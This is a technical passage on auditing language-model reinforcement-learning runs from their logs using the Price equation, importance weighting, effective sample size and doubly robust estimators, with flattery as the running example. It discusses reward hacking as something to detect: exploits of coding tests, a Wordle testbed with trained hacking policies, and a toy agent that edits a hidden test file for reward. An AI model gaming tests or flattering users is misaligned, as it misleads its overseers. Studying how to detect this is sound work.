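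The paper counts a trait as "hitchhiking" if the reward doesn't explicitly target it and its selection terms have a nonzero sum. For a behavior read from text, that sum is the entire change in frequency, so any untargeted behavior that became more or less common would qualify, even if a KL penalty or chance caused the change.

The design of the experiments provides better evidence that a trait's correlation with reward changes how often the trait appears. The simulation used the same rewards in every condition and varied only the trait's starting frequency and how strongly it correlated with quality, so differences between conditions with the same starting frequency must come from the correlation. The hint experiment varied the accuracy of the hints in the same way, but it had only three runs per condition, and outcomes differed widely within some conditions.

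For an audit, the equation is most useful for locating a change. The covariance for each update shows when a behavior rose, so an auditor can check for a new batch of prompts or a change in the reward at that point. An auditor can also split each covariance by type of response. In the flattery example, 60 percent of correct responses flatter, compared with 20 percent of wrong ones, and every correct response has the same weight of 1.2. The whole rise of 0.04 therefore comes from the shift from wrong to correct responses, and flattery did not become more common within either group. If the scorer had given a bonus for compliments, flattering correct responses would probably have gained more than plain correct ones.

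Each kind of response's contribution is harder to determine. One method multiplies each kind's change in probability by its score. The flattering, correct responses then contribute +0.06, the flattering, wrong ones −0.02, and the plain ones nothing. Another method first subtracts the average score of 0.40 from each score, as a covariance does. The plain, wrong responses then contribute 0.032, because their decline made flattery more frequent. Both sets of contributions add up to 0.04, and nothing in the equation favors either one. An auditor who reports these contributions should say how they were calculated.

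### Using advantages in place of measured changes

If the advantages in the training logs could predict how probabilities changed, an auditor wouldn't need the later checkpoint. Researchers have tested a version of this idea on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Researchers track it because it often falls sharply during reinforcement learning, leaving the model with little variety to learn from.

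The entropy at a given point in a response is the average of $-\log \pi(v)$ over possible next tokens $v$, so one can treat $-\log \pi(v)$ as a score and apply the Price equation. This score changes with the model, but the transmission term is minus the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which is negligible for small updates. That leaves selection. A model computes a raw number called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. If an update changes the logit of token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta z(v)$, the token's importance weight is about 1 plus $\Delta z(v)$ minus the average change, and so

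$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the logits of already likely tokens rise relative to the others. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the same formula by differentiating the entropy with respect to the logits.

The next step is to replace the measured logit change with a theoretical one. Under a simple policy-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$, *CE-GPPO* takes $\Delta z(v)$ to be $\eta\,\pi(v)A(v)$, where $A$ is the advantage. Under a natural policy gradient, which adjusts the step for how strongly the weights affect the probabilities, $\Delta z(v)$ is $\eta A(v)$. The change in entropy then depends on whether likely tokens tend to have high advantages. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), rewarding likely actions reduces entropy and rewarding rare ones increases it.

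For example, suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the natural-gradient version applies with a learning rate of 0.1. If only the likely token gets a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, and the entropy falls from 0.500 to 0.478. If only the rare token gets the reward, the entropy rises to 0.522. The formula predicts a change of 0.022 in each case.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the covariance matched the entropy differences exactly in its experiments and stayed mostly positive during training, which would explain a steady fall in entropy.

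Later studies found a much weaker fit. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and found that both versions of the covariance generally had small rank correlations with the change in entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted and actual entropy changes for individual tokens in three models, and the covariance formula's correlations were between about 0 and 0.05. The formula may still be right about the general trend, since a mostly positive covariance does predict falling entropy, but it is a poor predictor of changes at individual steps or tokens.

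The two groups offer different explanations. Jin and colleagues suspect the optimizer, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Hao and colleagues blame the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula uses the entropy at each point in a response, the token's probability, and whether clipping removed the token's gradient. Its correlations with the actual changes were between 0.39 and 0.42. It doesn't model AdamW either, so the optimizer is probably not the whole explanation.

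The formula predicts entropy changes much better when it uses measured logit changes. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms, excluded one run that collapsed, and compared successive saved checkpoints in the other 11. The covariance of log-probability with the actual logit change predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, with a correlation of 0.97 and a median error of 12.7 percent. Each configuration had only one run, and Yu and colleagues call the analysis diagnostic and leave causal tests to future work. Their checkpoints were also far apart, and the larger changes between them probably made a good fit easier to obtain than in the step-by-step studies. Even so, the contrast suggests that the least reliable step is the one from advantages to logit changes.

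When rewards are random, and so unrelated to what the model writes, advantages have no systematic relationship with log-probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the formula would then imply constant entropy and is unsuitable for this case. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards and found that the clipping settings alone could change entropy.

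As a predictor of frequency change, applied credit has the same weakness. It uses the weights the training code applied, so it can include the effect of clipping, but it doesn't include what the optimizer did with the gradients or how updates on one response changed the probability of others. An auditor therefore still has to measure whether a behavior such as flattery became more common.

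## Estimating the reward of a policy that was never run

Once an auditor knows that flattery became more common, they may want to know how much reward it contributed. They could estimate how much reward the model would have received if it had never flattered anyone. No such model was ever run, but the logs contain many responses without flattery, along with their rewards. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would do from data that another policy generated, can use these responses.

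### Removing the behavior from the logged policy

The simplest policy that never flatters is the logged policy conditioned on the absence of flattery. It gives flattering responses a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that the probabilities for each prompt still sum to one:

$$\pi_{\text{tar}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)}{P(s=0 \mid x)} \quad \text{if } s(x,y)=0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

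In the flattery example, 60 percent of responses are plain. The importance weight is therefore 0 for a flattering response and 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 for a plain one. Plain, correct responses make up 20 percent of the log, so the estimated reward is 0.20 × 1.67 × 1 = 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the logged policy.

The gap of 0.17 is the reward effect of 0.42 multiplied by the share of responses that flatter, 40 percent. Both the gap and the effect arise because the plain responses were wrong more often. A policy that only left out the compliments would still earn 0.5.

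The auditor can compute these weights without token probabilities, using only the behavior score of each response and the share of responses to that prompt that lack the behavior. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar shortcut for a policy that samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses tie, the weight of a response is $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the model's responses that score lower. In both cases the target policy only selects among responses the logging policy already writes, so the weights don't depend on response length.

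The share of plain responses has to be computed separately for each prompt. If three of the eight responses in a GRPO group flatter, the other five each get a weight of 8 / 5 = 1.6, which is equivalent to averaging their rewards. Using one share for the whole run would change the mix of prompts, because prompts where flattery is most common would count for less.

If all eight responses flatter, the group gives no estimate. A model that flatters 90 percent of the time would produce such a group on 43 percent of prompts. If those prompts are dropped, the average covers only the remaining ones, which may be quite different from those dropped. This is a failure of overlap, the condition that the logging policy has some chance of producing every response the target policy can produce.

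### Three ways to use the weights

Other counterfactuals involve a policy that isn't a selection from the log. An auditor might want to know what an early checkpoint would have earned on prompts that only appeared late in the run, or what the model would have earned with an instruction not to flatter. The auditor can often run such a policy, but scoring its responses can cost more than generating them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) notes that, for language models in general, generating text is cheap but ratings from human experts are not. The original scorer may also no longer exist. Importance weighting reuses the scores already in the log.

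Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the target policy's probability of token $t$ in response $i$ divided by the logging policy's. The weight of the whole response, $\omega_i$, is the product of these ratios. An agent's episode also contains tool outputs, but their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, as Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) show in *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems*.

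Whole-trajectory importance sampling multiplies each response's total reward $R_i$ by its weight and averages over all $n$ responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i R_i$$

Given overlap and correct probabilities, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible logs equals the target policy's true average reward, $V$. Its variance is $\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\omega^2R^2]-V^2\right)$, so a few very large weights can make any single estimate useless. The estimate can even fall outside the range of possible rewards.

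Per-decision importance sampling is for episodes that earn rewards along the way. It weights the reward at step $t$ by the choices made up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t \Big(\prod_{k\le t}\rho_{i,k}\Big)\, r_{i,t}$$

Later choices can't affect an earlier reward, so leaving out their ratios introduces no bias and usually reduces the variance. When the only reward comes at the end, as when a program checks the final answer, this formula gives the same result as the whole-trajectory one.

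Self-normalized importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i R_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

Suppose a log of 100 responses contains 66 plain ones instead of the expected 60, and 22 of the plain ones are correct. The whole-trajectory estimate is 22 × 1.67 / 100 = 0.37, while the self-normalized estimate is 22 / 66 = 0.33, because the surplus of plain responses cancels. The self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards and usually varies less from log to log.

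The self-normalized estimate is generally biased. With a single response, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that response's reward, so its expected value is the logging policy's average reward. In large samples, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of responses, but the estimate can still be far off if a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

### Effective sample size and what it misses

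The usual formula for the effective sample size is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

For a log of 1,000 responses, 600 of them plain, the effective sample size is exactly 600. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variance of a self-normalized average is about the ordinary variance of a single observation divided by the effective sample size, as long as the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged. The estimate of 0.33 in the example therefore has a standard error of about 0.02.

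The effective sample size can become very small. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) weighted 500 records of sepsis treatment by how an untuned language model would have treated the same patients. This left an effective sample size of 2.1, even though the method capped extreme ratios at every step.

A large effective sample size is less informative than a small one, because the formula uses only the responses in the log. If the target policy often writes something that the log happens not to contain, the weights won't show it.

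The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when it tried to estimate how often a model would exploit flaws in coding tests early in training, when exploits were too rare to count easily. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy write the start of a chain of reasoning, and had the original model continue it. Importance weights corrected for how unlikely the original model was to write that start itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 in a billion, while repeated sampling from the original model alone gave about 3 in 10,000.

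The formula is unbiased because very rare openings with enormous weights raise the average over many repetitions. Any one attempt almost never includes such an opening, so the estimate is usually too low. The openings all steered toward deliberate exploits, whereas most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of 56 exploits contained no exploit-related words. Later in training the estimates were too high, including an estimated probability of 1.4 when the measured rate was 0.35.

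Smoothing the weights can also hide the problem. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and tried to rank several policies using responses from one of them. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent of the log to over 80 percent, but the weighted estimates ranked only 47 percent of policy pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

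Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19 to 49 percent of logged responses were typical of the target policy, and they advise against relying on logs when this share is below 70 percent. They also derive a minimum standard error that grows as the share shrinks. This minimum is proportional to the noise in a given response's scores, so it is zero when the reward comes from a program that always scores the same response the same way. The coverage check is still useful in that case, because evening out the weights can't add responses missing from the log.

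### Why long responses are so difficult

The weight of a response is the product of one factor per token, so small differences between the two policies compound. Each factor averages 1 over tokens drawn from the logging policy. Suppose its square averages 1.01, which corresponds to the two policies' token probabilities typically differing by about 10 percent. If the factors are independent, the squared weight of a 1,000-token response averages $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by this average, so it would be about 190 for a log of four million responses.

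If each squared factor instead averages 1.0001, which corresponds to differences of about 1 percent, the average for the whole response is 1.105 and about 90 percent of the data still count.

A sample can fail to show how bad the first case is. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, as sums of many small terms tend to, the typical response has a weight of about 0.007, and the highest-weighted responses, roughly one in 1,200, carry half of the total weight. A log of 500 responses will probably contain none of those. The effective sample size calculated from its weights would typically be a handful, which is low but still far too high, since 500 / 21,000 is about 0.02.

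This is why the estimates by Soubki and colleagues worked much better for neighboring checkpoints than for checkpoints three updates apart. The same effect harms training when it uses old rollouts. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, and reward and test accuracy dropped sharply, even though the training code capped every weight at 8.

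An auditor can therefore use weights to compare checkpoints that are one or perhaps a few updates apart, depending on the learning rate and response length. For checkpoints further apart, it is better to generate and score new responses. A logged checkpoint's rewards on its own prompts are already recorded, so the auditor can read them from the log without using weights.

The policy that never flatters avoids this problem because its weights come from a count of responses instead of a product over tokens. Its effective sample size depends only on how often the model responds without flattery, regardless of response length.

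### Pooling rollouts from many checkpoints

A training run produces rollouts from hundreds of policies, and a target that is far from most of them may still be close to some. Tong and colleagues describe how to combine them, following the statistician Art Owen. Instead of dividing by the probability under the checkpoint that happened to write a response, the auditor divides by the average probability over all the checkpoints, each counted in proportion to the share $\alpha_j$ of responses it contributed:

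$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{tar}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, \pi_j(y \mid x)}$$

For example, suppose an early and a late checkpoint each generated half of the responses, the target is the late checkpoint, and one response is 100 times as probable under the late checkpoint as under the early one. If the early checkpoint generated that response, separate weighting gives it a weight of 100. Pooling gives it a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.98, whichever checkpoint generated it.

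Pooling also limits how large the weights can get. If the target policy contributed a tenth of the responses, the denominator is at least a tenth of the numerator, so no weight can exceed 10. The pool's expected effective sample size is then at least about as large as the target's own contribution. No comparable way of combining the logs could achieve much lower variance.

The method requires the auditor to calculate the probability of every response under every checkpoint in the pool, which takes saved weights and a lot of compute. All the checkpoints must also have drawn their prompts from the same mix, and the scorer must have stayed the same, or the pooled rewards won't all measure the same thing. As a compromise, the auditor can pool a few saved checkpoints from the part of the run in question.

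Responses are harder to pool when several checkpoints each wrote part of them, because the chance that a particular checkpoint wrote a particular token depends on the timing of the training system, which nobody can calculate. Tong and colleagues suggest dividing each token's probability by its probability under the checkpoint that wrote it. The average of the resulting estimates is still unbiased, but it lacks pooling's protection against large weights.

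### Weighting each token separately

Training code usually avoids the long product by giving each token only its own ratio. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this changes what is being estimated. Token-level weighting targets

$$\hat J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\, A_t\Big]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage under the logging policy. At each point in a logged response, this formula considers what would happen if the target policy chose the next token and the logging policy did everything before and after it. It then adds up the gains. The result can't account for the target policy reaching situations that the logging policy rarely reaches.

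Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 only if it first finds a hidden test file and then edits it. The logging policy takes each step with probability 0.1, so it earns 0.01 on average. The target policy takes each step with probability 0.5, so it would earn 0.25. Whole-trajectory weighting gives a successful episode a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, which yields the correct estimate of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. With token-level weights, changing only the first step adds 0.04 and changing only the second adds another 0.04, so the estimate is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. Token-level weighting can therefore greatly underestimate the reward of strategies that take several unusual steps in a row, which an auditor looking for reward hacking would want to detect.

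*FlashREINFORCE* gives an upper limit on this error, $2A_{\max}\left(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\right)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference between the policies' next-token distributions at position $t$. With 1,000 tokens and a difference of 0.0001 at each, the error is at most 2 percent of the largest advantage. If the differences are ten times larger, the limit is a hundred times larger, or twice the largest advantage, which is too loose to be useful. Token-level weights are therefore a reasonable approximation for training, where each update is small, but are risky for comparing policies that behave differently.

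An auditor who finds an effective sample size in the logs should check whether it was calculated from token weights or whole-response weights. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, calculate it from individual token ratios and note that length alone doesn't lower it. With an average squared ratio of 1.01, the effective sample size would be 99 percent of the tokens but only one in 21,000 whole responses.

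### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Every formula above divides by the probability the logging policy gave each token. The program that samples text and the program that trains the model can compute different values for that probability, even with identical weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a common pair of these programs and found large differences for some tokens. In extreme cases, one program gave a token a probability of 1 and the other gave it 0.

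Small numerical differences can have large effects in models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks, because the two programs may choose different subnetworks. Some developers also run the sampler at low precision to save time, which affects every token. Fakoor and colleagues trained a model on these low-precision rollouts with ordinary GRPO, and by the thirtieth iteration it did worse than the untrained model on all five of their benchmarks.

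For an audit, the denominator should be the probability that the sampler used. That probability may be missing. Yao and colleagues had to modify the sampling program they studied because it didn't directly return the adjusted probabilities from which it drew tokens. If the sampler excluded unlikely tokens altogether, a target policy that might choose those tokens doesn't overlap with the log, and no correction of the probabilities can fix that.

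It is safer to calculate the target policy's probabilities, which are the numerators of the importance weights, with the same program and settings that generated the log. If the numerators come from the trainer and the denominators from the sampler, the weights reflect differences between the two programs as well as between the policies.

A simple test is to use the logging policy as its own target. Every weight should then be 1, and the effective sample size should be 100 percent. When Landesberg and Narayan did this with a copy of their logging policy, they got 26 percent. An auditor who skipped the test could mistake a low effective sample size for evidence that two checkpoints behave differently.

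Training systems often cap the weights in response to the mismatch. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this improves training, but capping also biases reward estimates because it reduces the influence of the responses that the target policy favors most.

### A test on Wordle

Researchers can rarely compare off-policy estimates with the truth while knowing all the probabilities exactly. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (LessWrong, August 2026), Roussel did so with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that plays the word-guessing game Wordle. The model chooses from 156 words and has at most six guesses, so every importance weight can be computed.

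The logging policy played 2,000 games. At each guess it had a 15 percent chance of exploring a different word, so every valid word had some chance of appearing. The reward was deliberately flawed, giving more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A separate true score measured how quickly the model solved the game. Roussel counted a policy as hacking if it had a higher reward and a lower true score than the model all the policies descended from.

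Roussel then used the log to estimate the flawed reward of other policies, and ran each policy to check its estimate. The table gives the self-normalized estimates.

| Target policy | Effective sample size (share of log) | Estimated reward | Reward when run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, did not hack | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Plays worse | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
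| Plays better | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| First counted as hacking, later retracted | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Hacking, mild version | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacking, solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Hacking, solves few games | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Roussel had decided beforehand to trust estimates with an effective sample size of at least 0.05. All three that qualified were within about 0.015 of the measured reward. Roussel could tell from the log alone that the third policy earned less than the logging policy, whose reward was 0.396.

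A collapsed effective sample size did not reliably indicate hacking. All three hacking policies scored 0.00, but the policy that had simply become better at Wordle scored 0.03, which was also below the threshold. Another policy that scored 0.00 had appeared to be hacking in a noisy early evaluation, but two repetitions found almost no change in its true score. The policy that played worse scored well above the threshold.

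Roussel also tested whether any of six statistics could detect hacking itself, not just distance from the logging policy. The test compared one of the hacking policies with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. Several statistics, including the effective sample size, separated the two perfectly. But to count as specific to hacking, a statistic also had to track the estimated gap between reward and true score more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights, by a margin fixed in advance, and none of the six did. The test was fairly weak, because the gap for the hacking policy was estimated from the same weights that had already proved unreliable.

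A measure that looked more promising was how often a policy chose words that the logging policy would almost never choose except when exploring. Such words made up at most 5 percent of the harmless policies' choices and 15 or 16 percent of the hacking policies'. But this only measures how unfamiliar the words are, so it would miss a hack that uses familiar ones.

A collapsed effective sample size shows that the target policy concentrates on behavior that is rare in the log, so the estimate rests on little data. It doesn't show whether that behavior is better, worse or a reward hack, or whether the estimate is wrong. Of the five estimates whose effective sample size fell below the threshold, three were within 0.02 of the measured reward, and the other two missed by 0.06 and 0.12. The weights didn't distinguish the good estimates from the bad ones, so the auditor would have had to run the policies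 to find out which were which.

The off-policy results come from a single random seed, and the hackers are artificial. Roussel trained the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued the flawed reward, because seven attempts to produce a hacker by reinforcement learning had failed. A hacker that emerged during reinforcement learning might stay closer to the logging policy, since such training can only strengthen responses the model already samples. Roussel suggests repeating the test with doubly robust estimators, which combine the weights with a prediction of the reward and might remain accurate when the weights alone are not.

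## Doubly robust estimation: correcting a reward prediction with importance weights

The direct method estimates the reward of an unrun policy without importance weights, by training a model to predict rewards, having the policy write some responses, and averaging their predicted rewards. Its estimates vary little from log to log, but they are only as accurate as the predictions. A doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted average and corrects it with importance-weighted rewards from the log.

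Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that reward predictions often need correcting because people usually fit the predictor without knowing which policy they will evaluate. Its errors may therefore be concentrated on responses that the target policy writes often. In the flattery example, a predictor that returns 0.5 for every response matches the log's average reward but overstates the reward of a model that never flatters, which is 0.33.

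### Building the estimator

Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the predicted reward of a response and $\hat\omega_i$ the importance weight the auditor uses for logged response $i$. The hats mark quantities that may be wrong. The estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi_{\text{tar}}) + \hat\omega_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat r(x_i,\pi_{\text{tar}})$ is the average predicted reward of the responses that the target policy would write to prompt $x_i$. An auditor would compute it as follows:

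1. Fit a reward predictor.
2. Sample new responses to the logged prompts from the target policy, and average their predicted rewards.
3. For each logged response, subtract the predicted reward from the recorded one and multiply the difference by the importance weight.
4. Add the average of these weighted errors to the average from step 2.

For the policy that never flatters, step 2 means sampling from the logged checkpoint and discarding every response that flatters. If the original scorer still runs and takes little compute, the auditor can score the new responses with it and skip the other steps.

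To find the bias, let $r^*$ be the true expected reward of a response and $\omega$ its correct weight. The direct method's average error is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\omega(\hat r-r^*)]$, because the correct weights turn an average over the log into an average over the target policy. Step 4 adds $\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[\hat\omega(r^*-\hat r)]$ on average. The total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}]-V=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(\hat\omega-\omega)(r^*-\hat r)\big]$$

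The bias is the average product of the weight error and the prediction error. If either error is zero for every response, the bias is zero, however large the other error is. The derivation assumes overlap and a predictor that was not trained on the logged responses.

The table applies the formula to the policy that never flatters, whose true reward is 0.33. Flattering responses have a weight of zero throughout.

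| Predicted reward | Weight of plain responses | Predicted average | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every response (wrong) | 1.67 (right) | 0.80 | −0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if not (right) | 1 (wrong) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 for every response (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 0.80 | −0.28 | 0.52 |

In the first row, plain and correct responses make up 20 percent of the log and receive 0.2 more reward than predicted, while plain and wrong ones make up 40 percent and receive 0.8 less. The correction is 1.67 × (0.20 × 0.2 − 0.40 × 0.8) = −0.47, which removes the whole error. In the last row, the weights are 60 percent of their correct values, so the correction removes only 60 percent of the error.

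### What the extra protection is worth

If the log records the exact probability of every token, importance weighting alone is already unbiased, so the main reason to add a reward predictor is to reduce variance. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) say this is the only benefit that interests them.

The reduction in standard error depends on the predictor. With 1,000 logged responses to the flattery prompt and the right weights, plain importance weighting has a standard error of 0.021. Adding a prediction of 0.8 for every response raises it slightly, to 0.023. A constant prediction of 0.33 lowers it to 0.019, about the same as self-normalized weighting without a predictor. A predictor that separates correct answers from wrong ones removes all of the error except the sampling error in step 2. An auditor therefore gains little from a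 predictor that outputs only the average reward.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimator on nine classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a log by guessing a label at random for every example and recording only whether the guess was right, so the logging probabilities were known exactly. Over 500 repetitions, a simple linear predictor used alone (the direct method) had a large bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) reports a similar test. With random logging on a dataset whose labels are the 26 letters, the typical errors were 0.471 for the direct method, 0.047 for weighting and 0.036 for the doubly robust estimator.

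Protection from bias matters more when the auditor has to estimate the weights. Suppose the auditor wants to compare flattering responses with plain ones that are otherwise alike. The weights then depend on how likely a response is to flatter given the rest of its text. Samplers don't compute that probability, so the auditor has to estimate it with a classifier, which will make errors. With importance weighting alone, those errors bias the estimate, but adding a good reward predictor reduces the bias.

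Token probabilities that the auditor recomputes from a checkpoint are approximate, so they fall in between. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) attributes some of the error to the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which depends on what else is in the batch and on which tokens the engine reads as a prompt and which it generates one at a time.

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is at most the largest relative error in the weights times the average size of the prediction error. If small discrepancies compound until a weight is 2.7 times too large, its relative error is 1.7. Predictions that are off by 0.1 on average could then leave a bias of up to 0.17, so the sampler's own probabilities still need to be stored even when a predictor is used.

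In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error on a language model. They fine-tuned a model to write movie reviews and trained a second version on preferences derived from a sentiment classifier. They then estimated how often the second version's reviews would be preferred to the first's, using only reviews by the first. The true rate was 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong predictor and the model before fine-tuning as the wrong logging policy.

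When either the reward prediction or the importance weights were right, the error became much smaller as the sample grew. When both were right, it was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. When both were wrong, the error barely improved beyond 800 comparisons, because more data reduces variance but doesn't remove the bias.

Most of that paper is about training, which is a different use of the estimator. Its algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimated preference, minus a KL penalty. On a summarization task, an AI judge preferred the algorithm's summaries to those of seven competing methods in 57.5 to 98.5 percent of comparisons. This is evidence that the estimator makes a good training objective when the preference data are imperfect, but it doesn't show which behaviors an earlier run reinforced.

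### Episodes with many steps

So far, a whole response has counted as one action. Jiang and Li extend the estimator to sequences by applying the same correction at every step, starting from the end:

$$D_t=\hat v(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $\hat q(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted reward from step $t$ onward if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then follows the target policy, and $\hat v(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat q$ over the target policy's possible actions. The ratio $\rho_t$ covers only the action at step $t$. $D$ is zero after the last step, and $D_1$ is the estimate from the episode.

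The coding agent has to find a hidden test file and then edit it. Each step has a probability of 0.1 under the logging policy and 0.5 under the target policy. Importance weighting gives a successful episode a value of 25 and every other episode a value of 0. On average, one logged episode in a hundred succeeds, so a log of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no successes and giving an estimate of zero.

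If the predictions are right, $\hat v$ is 0.25 at the start and 0.5 once the agent has found the file. Every correction is then zero, and every episode gives exactly 0.25, including those in which the agent never finds the file. If all the predictions are half what they should be, a successful episode gives 12.625 and every other episode gives 0.125. The average is still correct, at 0.01 × 12.625 + 0.99 × 0.125 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is half that of plain weighting.

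Jiang and Li also derive the variance. For an episode without discounting,

$$\mathbb{V}_t[D_t]=\mathbb{V}_t[v(s_t)]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbb{V}_t[\rho_t\Delta_t\mid s_t]\big]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathbb{V}_{t+1}[r_t]\big]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[\rho_t^2\,\mathbb{V}_{t+1}[D_{t+1}]\big]$$

where $\Delta_t=\hat q-q$ is the prediction error and the subscripts mean "given everything before that step". The terms come, in order, from chance in which situation arises, the logging policy's choice of action, noise in the reward, and all later steps. A better predictor reduces only the variance that comes from the choice of action.

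When a model writes a single response, an accurate reward predictor may remove nearly all of the variance in a doubly robust estimate. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token, so transitions add no randomness after the prompt, and a program that checks answers usually adds no noise. With a perfect predictor, the only variance left would come from differences between prompts.

Long agent episodes are hard to evaluate even with a perfect reward predictor, because tools can return unpredictable results. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the state is the entire history and the reward comes at the end, as it often does for language-model agents. The doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if its predictions are perfect. But in this limit, the variance added at each step is multiplied by the square of the product of all earlier importance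 ratios. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token, the variance from a random tool result after 1,000 tokens is multiplied by about 21,000.

The sequential version also takes a lot of computation for text, because $\hat v$ requires a prediction for every possible next token. Treating the whole response as one action is more practical, since the auditor can sample a few responses from the target policy and average their predicted rewards.

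### Cases that double robustness doesn't cover

If a model flattered the user in every logged response to a prompt, the importance weights for a policy that never flatters are all zero, so the estimate for that prompt is the uncorrected reward prediction. Readers can't tell this from the final average, so an auditor should report how many prompts had no logged response without flattery.

Weak overlap has a similar effect. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when the weights in a log are nearly all close to zero and the prediction errors all have the same sign, the doubly robust estimate keeps almost all of the direct method's error. In one run that Soubki and colleagues studied, the weights averaged 0.26 instead of 1. If an auditor's predictions there were all 0.2 too high, the correction would remove only about 0.05 of that 0.2. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix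 a uniform error like this one, but not errors on kinds of response missing from the log.

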